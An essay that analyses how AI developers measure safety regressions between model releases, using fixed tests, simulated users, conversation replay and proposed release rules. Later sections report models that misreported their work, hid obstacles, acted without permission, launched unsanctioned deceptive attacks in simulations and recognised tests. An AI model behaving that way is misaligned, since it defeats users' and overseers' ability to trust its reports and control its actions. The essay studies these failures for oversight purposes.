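OpenAI builds tests from conversations that existing models handled badly. This finds hard cases efficiently, but it favors models whose failures weren't used to build the test.

A test made only of an old model's failures can give that model a score of 0% and an equally good new model 90%. It also leaves out most of the new model's failures. If each model independently fails 100 of 1,000 requests, they will share only about ten failures, so the test omits about 90 requests that the new model fails.

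The bias can even make a much worse model look better. If the new model failed 300 of the 1,000 requests, three times as many as the old model, it would still fail only about 30 of the 100 in the test. It would score about 70%, compared with the old model's 0%.

Real tests are less extreme than this because some requests are hard for every model, so failures overlap more. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so an old model will pass some of the requests it once failed. OpenAI reruns the older models for its tables, which is why they score well above zero. But the test still won't include the new model's characteristic failures until someone finds and adds them.

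OpenAI acknowledged this effect in its card for GPT-6 Astra, which includes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI wrote that it expected lower scores for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol because it had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to make Astra's training data, which is a good check on whether Astra had only learned to resist one attacker's style. But Astra would still have an advantage as the newer model if this attacking model also targeted older models.

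Anthropic has published three different tests of how Claude responds to suicide and self-harm. The figures are the share of appropriate responses.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer test conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing real conversations with older models | 36% | 73% | 91% |

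Compared with Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 had half as many failures on the first test, about two-thirds fewer on the second and 86% fewer on the third. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were nearly tied on single messages but 18 points apart on the real conversations. All three models look nearly perfect if you see only the first row.

Users shared the real conversations through a feedback button, and older Claude models had sometimes handled them poorly. Anthropic says this test measures whether a model can recover, not how likely it is to respond well from the start.

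Anthropic's sycophancy tests gave even more conflicting results. In long conversations with a simulated user, Opus 4.5 was far less sycophantic than Opus 4.1. But when Anthropic had Opus 4.5 continue older real conversations, it corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes this difference to having trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes to a degree users might find excessive, and having reduced this tendency in Opus.

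### GPT-5.1 in November 2025

GPT-5.1 came in two versions, Instant and Thinking. OpenAI compared each with the GPT-5 model it replaced, using fixed tests and early A/B tests with real users. For Instant, that model was the October 3 update.

| Version and subject | Fixed test, old and new score | Early online result |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | 0.944 → 0.883 | Slight improvement, low confidence |
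| Instant, emotional reliance | 0.986 → 0.945 | Regression, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | 0.466 → 0.684 | Slight improvement, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 0.812 → 0.785 | Improvement, high confidence |

Instant's failure rate doubled on the mental health test, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and almost quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI called both declines in score slight, which they are in percentage points. Instant still did far better than the August version of GPT-5, which scored only 0.251 on mental health in the same table.

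The online results agreed with the fixed test on emotional reliance and disagreed on mental health, but OpenAI had little confidence in either. For self-harm and suicide, the online results showed no clear change for Instant and an uncertain improvement for Thinking. The most reliable online result in the table showed that Thinking's replies to real users improved on emotional reliance, even though its fixed-test score fell.

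Both results could be correct. Suppose 1% of an old model's conversations go wrong, and the model makes things worse in 10% of those. With its successor, only 0.25% of conversations go wrong, but the model makes things worse in 20% of those. A test that starts from conversations that have already gone wrong would show the failure rate doubling. In real use, the number of people harmed would halve, from 100 to 50 per 100,000 conversations.

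This could explain the results for GPT-5.1 Thinking, although OpenAI didn't test the explanation. Even if it's correct, the fixed test is still useful, because the people who end up in those bad conversations may be in the most danger, and the new model would serve them worse.

Thinking also had lower scores for harassment, hate and sexual content, and its score for self-harm requests that included images fell from 0.976 to 0.936. OpenAI reported no online results for these categories, so readers can't tell whether real users would have noticed a difference.

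### Replaying real conversations

Fixed tests can't estimate how often a problem will occur, and live traffic is available only once people are using the model. OpenAI fills this gap with deployment simulation, which it used to make its traffic estimates for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method works.

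The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and delete everything that follows each one. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and an autograder marks which replies are violations. The share marked is the forecast of the violation rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same grader on its replies to users and compare the two rates.

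The team analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 Thinking models. They included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions could matter more for sensitive subjects, since someone who wants to talk about suicide may well prefer a temporary chat.

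Replay predicted the direction of large changes much better than the fixed tests did. In 13 cases where the real rate of a violation changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay got the direction right 12 times. The fixed tests got it right seven times, hardly better than chance. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the fixed tests in 16.

For violent wrongdoing, results on the fixed test and in real traffic moved in opposite directions between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The failure rate on the fixed test rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while violations in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, as replay had predicted.

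Forecasting the exact rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Some errors were far larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

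The researchers registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance. They revised these after the release, once they had improved the simulation, but before they looked at the results. The table compares the predictions with the results for six subjects, in violations per 100,000 replies.

| Subject | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
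| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast was quite close for sexual content but badly wrong for emotional reliance. The forecast emotional reliance rate for GPT-5.4 was slightly below GPT-5.2's actual rate, but the real rate was two and a half times GPT-5.2's, so a developer relying on the forecast would have had no warning of the increase.

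Williams and colleagues also compared replay with the simple assumption that each violation will be as common as it was with the previous model. Replay did not beat this assumption overall across the 20 types of behavior, but it did better on 8 of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these types, but they don't know in advance which ones they will be.

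For the same reason, the strong correlation between predicted and actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) doesn't show that the method can predict changes. Sexual content is always much more common than extremism, so any method that ranks them correctly will produce a high correlation, even if it can't predict when either will rise.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users wrote, so OpenAI should be able to reduce them. Its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 reports a median error of only 1.2 times for disallowed content. To get this figure, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations again and compared the results with its original responses. The 1.2 therefore measures how closely the simulation reproduces a model already in use and, unlike the 1.5, leaves out the extra error from forecasting a new model.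 OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much in the meantime.

Another advantage of replay is that models have trouble recognizing it as a test, and a model may behave better when it recognizes one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labeled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. It correctly labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each of the coding, math and alignment tests. Those tests did not include OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which may be harder to recognize because they also come from real traffic.

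### What outsiders can check

Only the developer has the private conversations that replay needs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), also from OpenAI, tried a public substitute called WildChat. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

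Forecasts from about 100,000 WildChat conversations were better than one might expect from such old data. They were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would do better, the WildChat forecasts were right about 64% of the time. That is better than chance, but an outsider who used them to check a developer's claim about one subject would be wrong fairly often.

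In about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations, the user sent no more than two messages. Participants also knew their conversations might become public, so they probably left out their most personal problems. Sheahan and Carroll mention this concern themselves. To study self-harm and mental health, outside researchers will probably still need simulated users or access to private data.

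### The July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it published results from three of the four methods. The table compares Sol with GPT-5.5.

| Subject | Fixed test | Simulated users | Replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.944 → 0.948 | not tested | Violations up 40% |
| Mental health | not reported | 0.820 → 0.991 | Violations down about 40% |
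| Emotional reliance | not reported | 0.915 → 0.953 | No significant change reported |
| Self-harm | 0.917 → 0.945 | 0.868 → 0.856 | No significant change reported |

The fixed test gave no hint of the rise in sexual content that replay predicted. Sol even scored slightly better on it than GPT-5.5.

One possible explanation is that Sol had become less strict in ordinary conversations that the fixed test doesn't contain. The test collects cases that earlier models got wrong, so it would miss, for example, a romantic story that every earlier model kept within the rules but Sol didn't.

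The forecast may also be wrong. OpenAI used a lenient statistical threshold, and replay got the direction of change for sexual content wrong in all three of the earlier releases that Williams and colleagues examined. It predicted a rise for GPT-5.1, when the rate fell, and falls for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, when the rate rose. Two of the three real changes were small, and OpenAI has improved the simulation since. Even so, the predicted 40% rise is a reason to watch live traffic closely, but it isn't a reliable estimate.

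For mental health, both available methods showed improvement, but by very different amounts. Failures with simulated users fell by 95%, from 18% to 0.9% of messages, while replay predicted a fall of about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. In October 2025, the fixed test also showed a much larger improvement than OpenAI estimated for live traffic. If a developer uses a hard test to guide its work, we should expect the model to improve more on that test than elsewhere.

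On self-harm, Sol improved on the fixed test but did slightly worse with simulated users. That decline was only about one point and could easily be noise. A month later, the test with simulated users showed a much clearer decline.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in August

For the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result again depends on which version of GPT-5.5 Instant serves as the comparison.

| Test | Original GPT-5.5 Instant | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
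|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, simulated users | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.901 |
| Self-harm, fixed test | 0.844 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | not reported | 54.0 |

HealthBench Professional tests how well and how safely a model handles tasks from clinicians, on a scale of 0 to 100. Sol gained 15.6 points on it and made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on three sets of difficult prompts. Both improvements are large, but OpenAI measured them against the original GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol's self-harm score with simulated users also improved against that version.

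The regression appears only in comparison with the June update, the version people were using. The score fell by a statistically significant 6.6 points, and the share of messages that broke the self-harm policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Without HealthBench Professional results for the June update, readers can't tell how much health performance improved over the same step.

These are shares of messages, so the share of conversations with a violation could be much higher. If each conversation had ten replies and violations occurred at random, 29% of conversations with the June update and 65% with Sol would contain at least one. If the violations all fell in the same few conversations, the shares would be about 3% and 10%. OpenAI doesn't report which is closer to the truth.

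The fixed test showed practically no change. In online tests, OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the offline and online results differed.

The results may disagree because the simulated users behave in ways that real people rarely do, or because ChatGPT's other safeguards caught some of Sol's bad replies. The June update's score may also have been unusually high. It had jumped from 0.852 to 0.967 in about a month, and OpenAI writes that these simulations have helped it improve its models. If part of that jump came from learning to handle these particular simulated users, part of Sol's decline would matter little for real users.

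The online test may also have been too small to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues found self-harm violations in roughly 4 to 6 of every 100,000 replies from earlier Thinking models. If the new model raised the true rate from 5 to 7.5 per 100,000, OpenAI would need about 1.6 million replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, by the formula given earlier. If the rate tripled, as it did with simulated users, it would reach 15 per 100,000, and about 160,000 replies from each model would be enough.

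OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its online tests, although it described those for GPT-5.1 as relatively small. The test for Sol could therefore easily have missed a moderate increase, though its result makes a very large one less likely, depending on how many replies OpenAI checked.

Even in large samples of live traffic, a difference between the month before a release and the month after may not be due to the new model. Williams and colleagues found that violation rates often varied more from week to week with one model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product. An A/B test avoids much of this problem by giving the old and new models to different users at the same time.

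### Long conversations

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. In its example, the model correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions their intent, but after many messages over a long time, it gives an answer that violates those safeguards. OpenAI explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

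OpenAI is unlikely to have admitted a weakness like this without good reason, but it gave no failure rates for conversations of different lengths. Anthropic's figures show a similar decline. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages with clear risk but to only 56% of longer scenarios. Some of this 41-point gap is probably due to a stricter standard, because the longer test also checked for things like whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing.

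Long conversations would also contain more failures even if the safeguards never weakened. A model that gets 99% of its replies right has about a 95% chance of getting through five replies without a mistake, but only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred. To show that the safeguards weaken, a researcher would have to put the same message at different points in otherwise similar conversations and compare the replies. The cause makes little difference to users, who can be harmed in either case.

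The four methods handle conversation length differently. OpenAI's fixed tests include very long conversations, but most of the replies in them were written by a model other than the one being tested. Simulated users can keep talking for as long as the developer likes, and they are the only way to see a model's own mistakes build up before its release. With replay, the new model writes only one reply. The researchers report that in early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This is reassuring about the average conversation, but dangerous conversations are so rare that they would barely affect that average.

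Results also depend on how a developer picks its sample. For the July forecast, OpenAI chose conversations at random and regenerated the last reply in each. If every conversation contributes one reply, a 200-message exchange with a desperate user counts the same as a request for a recipe. Choosing replies at random from all traffic would give the long exchange much more weight.

### How many people a small rate reaches

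OpenAI called the 40% increase in its July forecast notable but said the absolute rate would remain low. It concluded that Sol still met its safety standard and that the overall risk had not materially changed.

This argument has some merit. A rate of 0.07% means that more than 99.9% of replies contain no disallowed sexual content. Many of the rest may be mild, such as a scene in an adult's story that goes a little too far, and the product's filters may block some of them. When a rate is very low, a few cases or grading mistakes can also change it by a large percentage.

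But ChatGPT writes an enormous number of replies. For every billion, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% means 200,000 more violations, and the predicted improvement in mental health would prevent about 100,000 bad responses and leave about 200,000. Failures that a typical user rarely sees can therefore still add up to a lot of harm. These totals alone don't show whether a release is acceptable, since almost any failure rate looks alarming when multiplied by a billion.

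An overall rate also mixes people who are at risk with people who are not. It equals the share of replies that concern a subject multiplied by the failure rate within that subject. An overall rate of 0.02% means the model fails in 2% of mental health replies if those make up 1% of all replies, but in 20% if they make up only 0.1%. A model that fails in 20% would be dangerous for anyone in distress, yet it would have the same score as one that fails in 2%. OpenAI's July forecast gives only the overall rate.

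The failure rate within a subject matters more when the same people keep returning to that subject. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, writes that millions of people use chatbots as their main or only mental health support. If a model fails 2% of the time and the failures are independent, someone who receives 50 replies about their distress has a 64% chance of getting at least one bad reply. Most bad replies won't lead to disaster, but a person with no therapist or close friend may have nobody to tell them that a reply was wrong.

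## How developers handle a regression they have found

Developers usually start by reading the failures, because a lower score does not always mean a worse model. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that the lower score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. It left the score in the table and added a note, which was more open than dropping the prompts. Rescoring both models without those prompts would have shown whether any decline remained.

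If the regression is real, the developer has five main choices.

| Response | What it protects | Who remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Release and monitor | The new model's benefits for other users | Anyone who gets a bad reply before the developer acts |
| Add a filter or age restriction | Users of the product that has it | Users of products without it, and people it misses |
| Patch the model | Everyone who gets the update | People who used the model before the patch |
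| Roll back | Everyone, from the new fault | People already harmed, and anyone the old model served badly |
| Withhold | The public, from the new fault | Users of the old model, and outsiders if the company runs the new one internally |

OpenAI chose to release and monitor GPT-5.6 Sol in August, and promised to investigate why its offline and online tests disagreed about self-harm. It had made the same promise in almost the same words in May, when it launched GPT-5.5 Instant, and in August it did not say what it had learned since. Monitoring would be a stronger safeguard if developers announced beforehand what result would make them withdraw a model.

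A developer can also limit where it offers a model. OpenAI made the August version of Sol available only for chats in ChatGPT and left the older version in its work and coding products. This kept the regression out of those products, but people are most likely to talk about self-harm in ordinary chat.

A rollback is fast when the old version is ready to use, as it was for GPT-4o, but it brings back the old version's faults. Rolling back from Sol to the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant would probably have improved answers about self-harm but increased factual errors.

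### GPT-5.5 Instant: filters first, then patches

In its May 5 launch post, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI presented ChatGPT's new default model as smarter and more accurate, and said that hundreds of millions of people use Instant daily. In the system card, OpenAI reported that the model scored significantly lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore (0.703, down from 0.867) and sexual content (0.806, down from 0.857). The score for sexual content involving minors also fell, from 0.845 to 0.810, but not significantly.

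OpenAI did not explain what caused the declines. It described two protections outside the model. An extra safeguard is meant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, and stricter limits on sexual content and gore apply to users OpenAI believes may be under 18. It mentioned no similar safeguard against gore for adults, although gore had the largest decline.

A filter makes up for a regression only if the old model lacked it or had a weaker one. Suppose the old model breaks the policy in 10% of difficult conversations and the new one in 15%, and a filter blocks 90% of the bad replies. If only the new model has the filter, users get bad replies in 1.5% of these conversations instead of 10%. If both models have it, the rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the same 50% increase as without a filter. The May card doesn't specify whether GPT-5.3 Instant had the filter.

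It also doesn't specify whether the filter covers businesses that reach the model through the API. If the filter doesn't cover them, their users were exposed to the full regression unless those businesses had added their own filters.

Age limits depend on OpenAI's guess about a user's age, so a teenager it mistakes for an adult gets the adult rules. Even teenagers it identifies correctly may get bad answers. In August, OpenAI published its first scores on its standards for teenagers. The tests used difficult conversations, and the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.789 for gore and 0.637 for eating disorders. ChatGPT's other safeguards may have caught some of the failures, but readers in May had no figures to judge the protection OpenAI was citing.

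OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant later in May and again in June. The August card scores all the versions together, so its figures differ from those in the launch card.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Sexual | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 |
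| Self-harm, fixed test | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 |
| Eating disorders, under 18 | not reported | 0.637 | 0.657 | 0.635 |

The May update reversed most of the regression. The failure rate for sexual content involving minors fell from 17.1% to 0.9%, below GPT-5.3 Instant's 12.8%, and the gore score came within two points of its old level. The update arrived in the same month as the launch, so people used the original version for at most 26 days before a fix was available.

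In June, the self-harm score rose by six points, but the failure rate for sexual content involving minors went back up to 6.1%. The scores in that row fit a set of about 116 conversations, which would mean one failure in May and seven in June. If the June version failed the same conversation as the May version and six others, the McNemar test gives p = 0.031. If it passed that conversation and failed seven others, the test gives p = 0.070. The June update may therefore have undone part of the May repair, but the evidence is borderline.

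A patch that works well in one sensitive subject may have no effect in another. The score for eating disorders, for example, was the same at the end as at the start, with more than a third of answers breaking the teen standard. It rose to 0.808 only with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI lists the scores without saying what it changed in either update, so readers can't tell how far the repair extends beyond the test.

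### Patching before release

If a developer finds and fixes a fault before release, users never encounter it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a case. SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, tested several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on November 17, 2026. One early variant, which had its biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although earlier pre-release models had refused under similar conditions.

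SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. After the fix, the model refused every request in the test, even without the filters.

Every variant with the full set of safeguards refused the requests from the start, so a tester who could only access the finished product would have missed the problem. The fault still mattered because the filters were the only protection, and someone could have found a way around them.

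### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had improved on "laziness", or giving up on a task too easily, but it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

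Jain described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and continuing when the model "hits friction". It resembles the trade-off between harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to delete duplicate files, but the agent lacks permission to open one folder. A careful agent would finish the other folders and ask about the locked one, rather than abandon the whole job or find another employee's password and delete the files anyway. Training that rewards only finished tasks would favor using the password, especially if the grader never checks how the agent got in.

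The two faults are worse together. If the agent reports only that it has finished, the user has no reason to check the locked folder and may not discover the mistake until the files cannot be recovered.

Neither Pearl nor Jackson gives scores for the two declines, so outsiders can't compare them with the regressions OpenAI accepted in other models. One plausible reason for the stricter decision is that Astra can act on a user's computer, where a single mistake can destroy data. But a bad reply to a suicidal user can't be undone either. OpenAI has not published a rule for when a decline blocks a release and when it only calls for monitoring.

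Withholding the model left users with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had presented it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. But Jackson cites a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The attacks included creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so its behavior elsewhere is harder to predict.

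### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right call and deserves credit for it, but argues that no private company should have the final say. Withholding a model loses a company money and customers, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. A competitor could also use the delay to release its own model with less care. Jackson wants a regulatory framework that lets governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

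Jackson also doubts that OpenAI has earned this much trust. Its failures to secure models internally let AI agents target outside organizations. When its agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks. Canceling a release doesn't prevent incidents like these, since a company can keep using the model itself.

According to public accounts, OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults through its own tests. The main difficulty with Jackson's proposal is that a regulator would need similar tests and access to unreleased models. SecureBio's work suggests that outsiders can test such models well when a developer gives them early access and switches off the filters. But OpenAI gave that access voluntarily, and it could have released the model without acting on the findings.

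### The same two faults in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI said it would keep building on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model while it worked on the faults. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after the cancellation. By then OpenAI was testing related behavior separately. Its October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on obeying restrictions, deceptive interactions with users and "blocker deception", which appears to mean concealing an obstacle to completing a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on blocker deception.

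According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported in its card that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

OpenAI therefore released a model that was worse in at least one aspect of honest reporting than the version people already had. The highlights mention no regression in staying within authorization, but they refer only to "most" tests, so results on an individual test could still have declined. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show how much of GPT-6.1's problem OpenAI had fixed, and the remaining fault may be much milder than the original.

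Mowshowitz is skeptical of the similar scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so an equal score may hide worse behavior in real use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, written ten days after the release, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that "mission creep" (going beyond what the user wanted) was common. This is one commentator's impression, based partly on other users' feedback, without a failure rate.

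### A release rule for each category

A developer could avoid some case-by-case judgment by setting a limit in advance on how much worse a new model may be in any category. Medical researchers use a similar method, called a non-inferiority test, to check that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. For each category, the rule would be

(s_new − s_old) − 1.645 × SE > −δ

Here s_new and s_old are the two models' scores, SE is the standard error of their difference, and δ is the margin, the largest decline the developer will accept. The left side is the lower 95% confidence bound for the change. With a margin of two points, the developer releases the model only if that bound is above −0.02 in every category.

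Take GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score with simulated users, which fell from 0.967 to 0.901. The measured change is −0.066. The lower bound is always below the measured change, so Sol fails the rule however large the test is. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of messages, but if there were 300 independent messages per model, the standard error would be

√[(0.967 × 0.033 + 0.901 × 0.099) ÷ 300] ≈ 0.020

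The lower bound would then be about −0.099, so Sol would pass only with a margin of about ten points. Even the upper bound, −0.033, would be beyond the two-point margin, which would be good evidence that Sol really was more than two points worse on this test.

Sol would pass easily if it were compared with the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 0.839, because the lower bound would be about +0.017. A developer should therefore compare a new model with the version people currently have. It should also keep an older version as a second reference, because a model that loses just under two points in each of five releases could end up almost ten points worse without breaking the rule.

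Unlike OpenAI's usual significance test, the release rule requires strong evidence that any decline is small, so a small test set makes the new model more likely to fail. GPT-5.5 Instant had two statistically significant declines at launch, but with a two-point margin it would have failed in at least five of the eight categories: gore, hate, extremism, sexual content, and sexual content involving minors.

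Blocking the launch of GPT-5.5 Instant would have kept users on its predecessor, which made significantly more factual errors, particularly on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. But if OpenAI could have made the May update without first releasing the model, the delay would have been less than a month.

The rule can also block a perfectly good model. Suppose the old and new models both have a true pass rate of 95%, and each answers 53 separate conversations. The standard error is about 0.042, and the new model has only about a 12% chance of passing with a two-point margin. To give it an 80% chance, the developer would have to widen the margin to about 10.5 points, which would let through the kind of decline the rule is meant to stop. To keep the two-point margin, it would need

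n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,470

conversations per model in that category.

More conversations are needed when the model has to pass in every category. With 13 independent categories and an 80% chance of passing each, an equally good model would pass them all only about 5% of the time. Raising that overall chance to 80% would take about 3,370 conversations per category, or nearly 44,000 altogether. An autograder could grade that many, but finding thousands of realistic and varied conversations about a rare subject would be much harder.

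Testing both models on the same conversations reduces the number of conversations needed. If two equally good models get different results on only 4% of conversations, about 620 conversations, instead of 1,470, are enough for an 80% chance in one category.

A developer could also vary the margin by subject, allowing perhaps five points for gore and one for sexual content involving minors. But a stricter margin needs more data, and the most serious subjects often have the fewest real examples. Some of OpenAI's test sets look far too small for this. Under-18 scores for eating disorders rose by 17 points between the June update and Sol, yet OpenAI found no statistically significant differences in those tests. Assuming separate samples and the usual 5% significance level, a gain that large would have been significant with about 50 conversations per model.

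The rule would work best with three possible results. The developer would release a model that clearly passes, hold back one that is clearly worse than the margin allows, and run more conversations when the evidence is too weak to show either.

### What frameworks and laws require

The developers' own safety frameworks have no rule like this for everyday harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement that could cause severe harm. It requires safeguards when a model reaches a fixed level of capability, such as "High". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also focus on severe or catastrophic risks.

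OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model with High capability in biology and cybersecurity, so its Preparedness Framework required special safeguards in those areas. The framework did not cover the model's lower safety scores for gore and sexual content. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI had promised to treat behavior problems as possible reasons to block a launch, but it set no numerical threshold for doing so.

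The best-known laws on advanced AI make a similar distinction. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Thousands of separate conversations that each hurt one person would not meet that definition, even if their combined harm were greater.

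The European Union's AI Act defines harm more broadly. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, which can include one person's death or serious harm to someone's health. But the reporting duty begins only when an incident occurs, so it doesn't require a developer to report a lower self-harm score found before release, even though that score is a warning that an incident may happen.

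California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, deals with everyday harm more directly. It requires operators of companion chatbots, which the law defines by their ability to meet users' social needs, to have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made.

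The number of referrals in the annual report would be a poor measure of whether a new model had become worse. If the new model missed more signs of suicidal thinking, it would make fewer referrals, and fewer users could appear to have been in crisis. Regulators would learn more from the share of at-risk users who received a referral, measured for both the old and new models.
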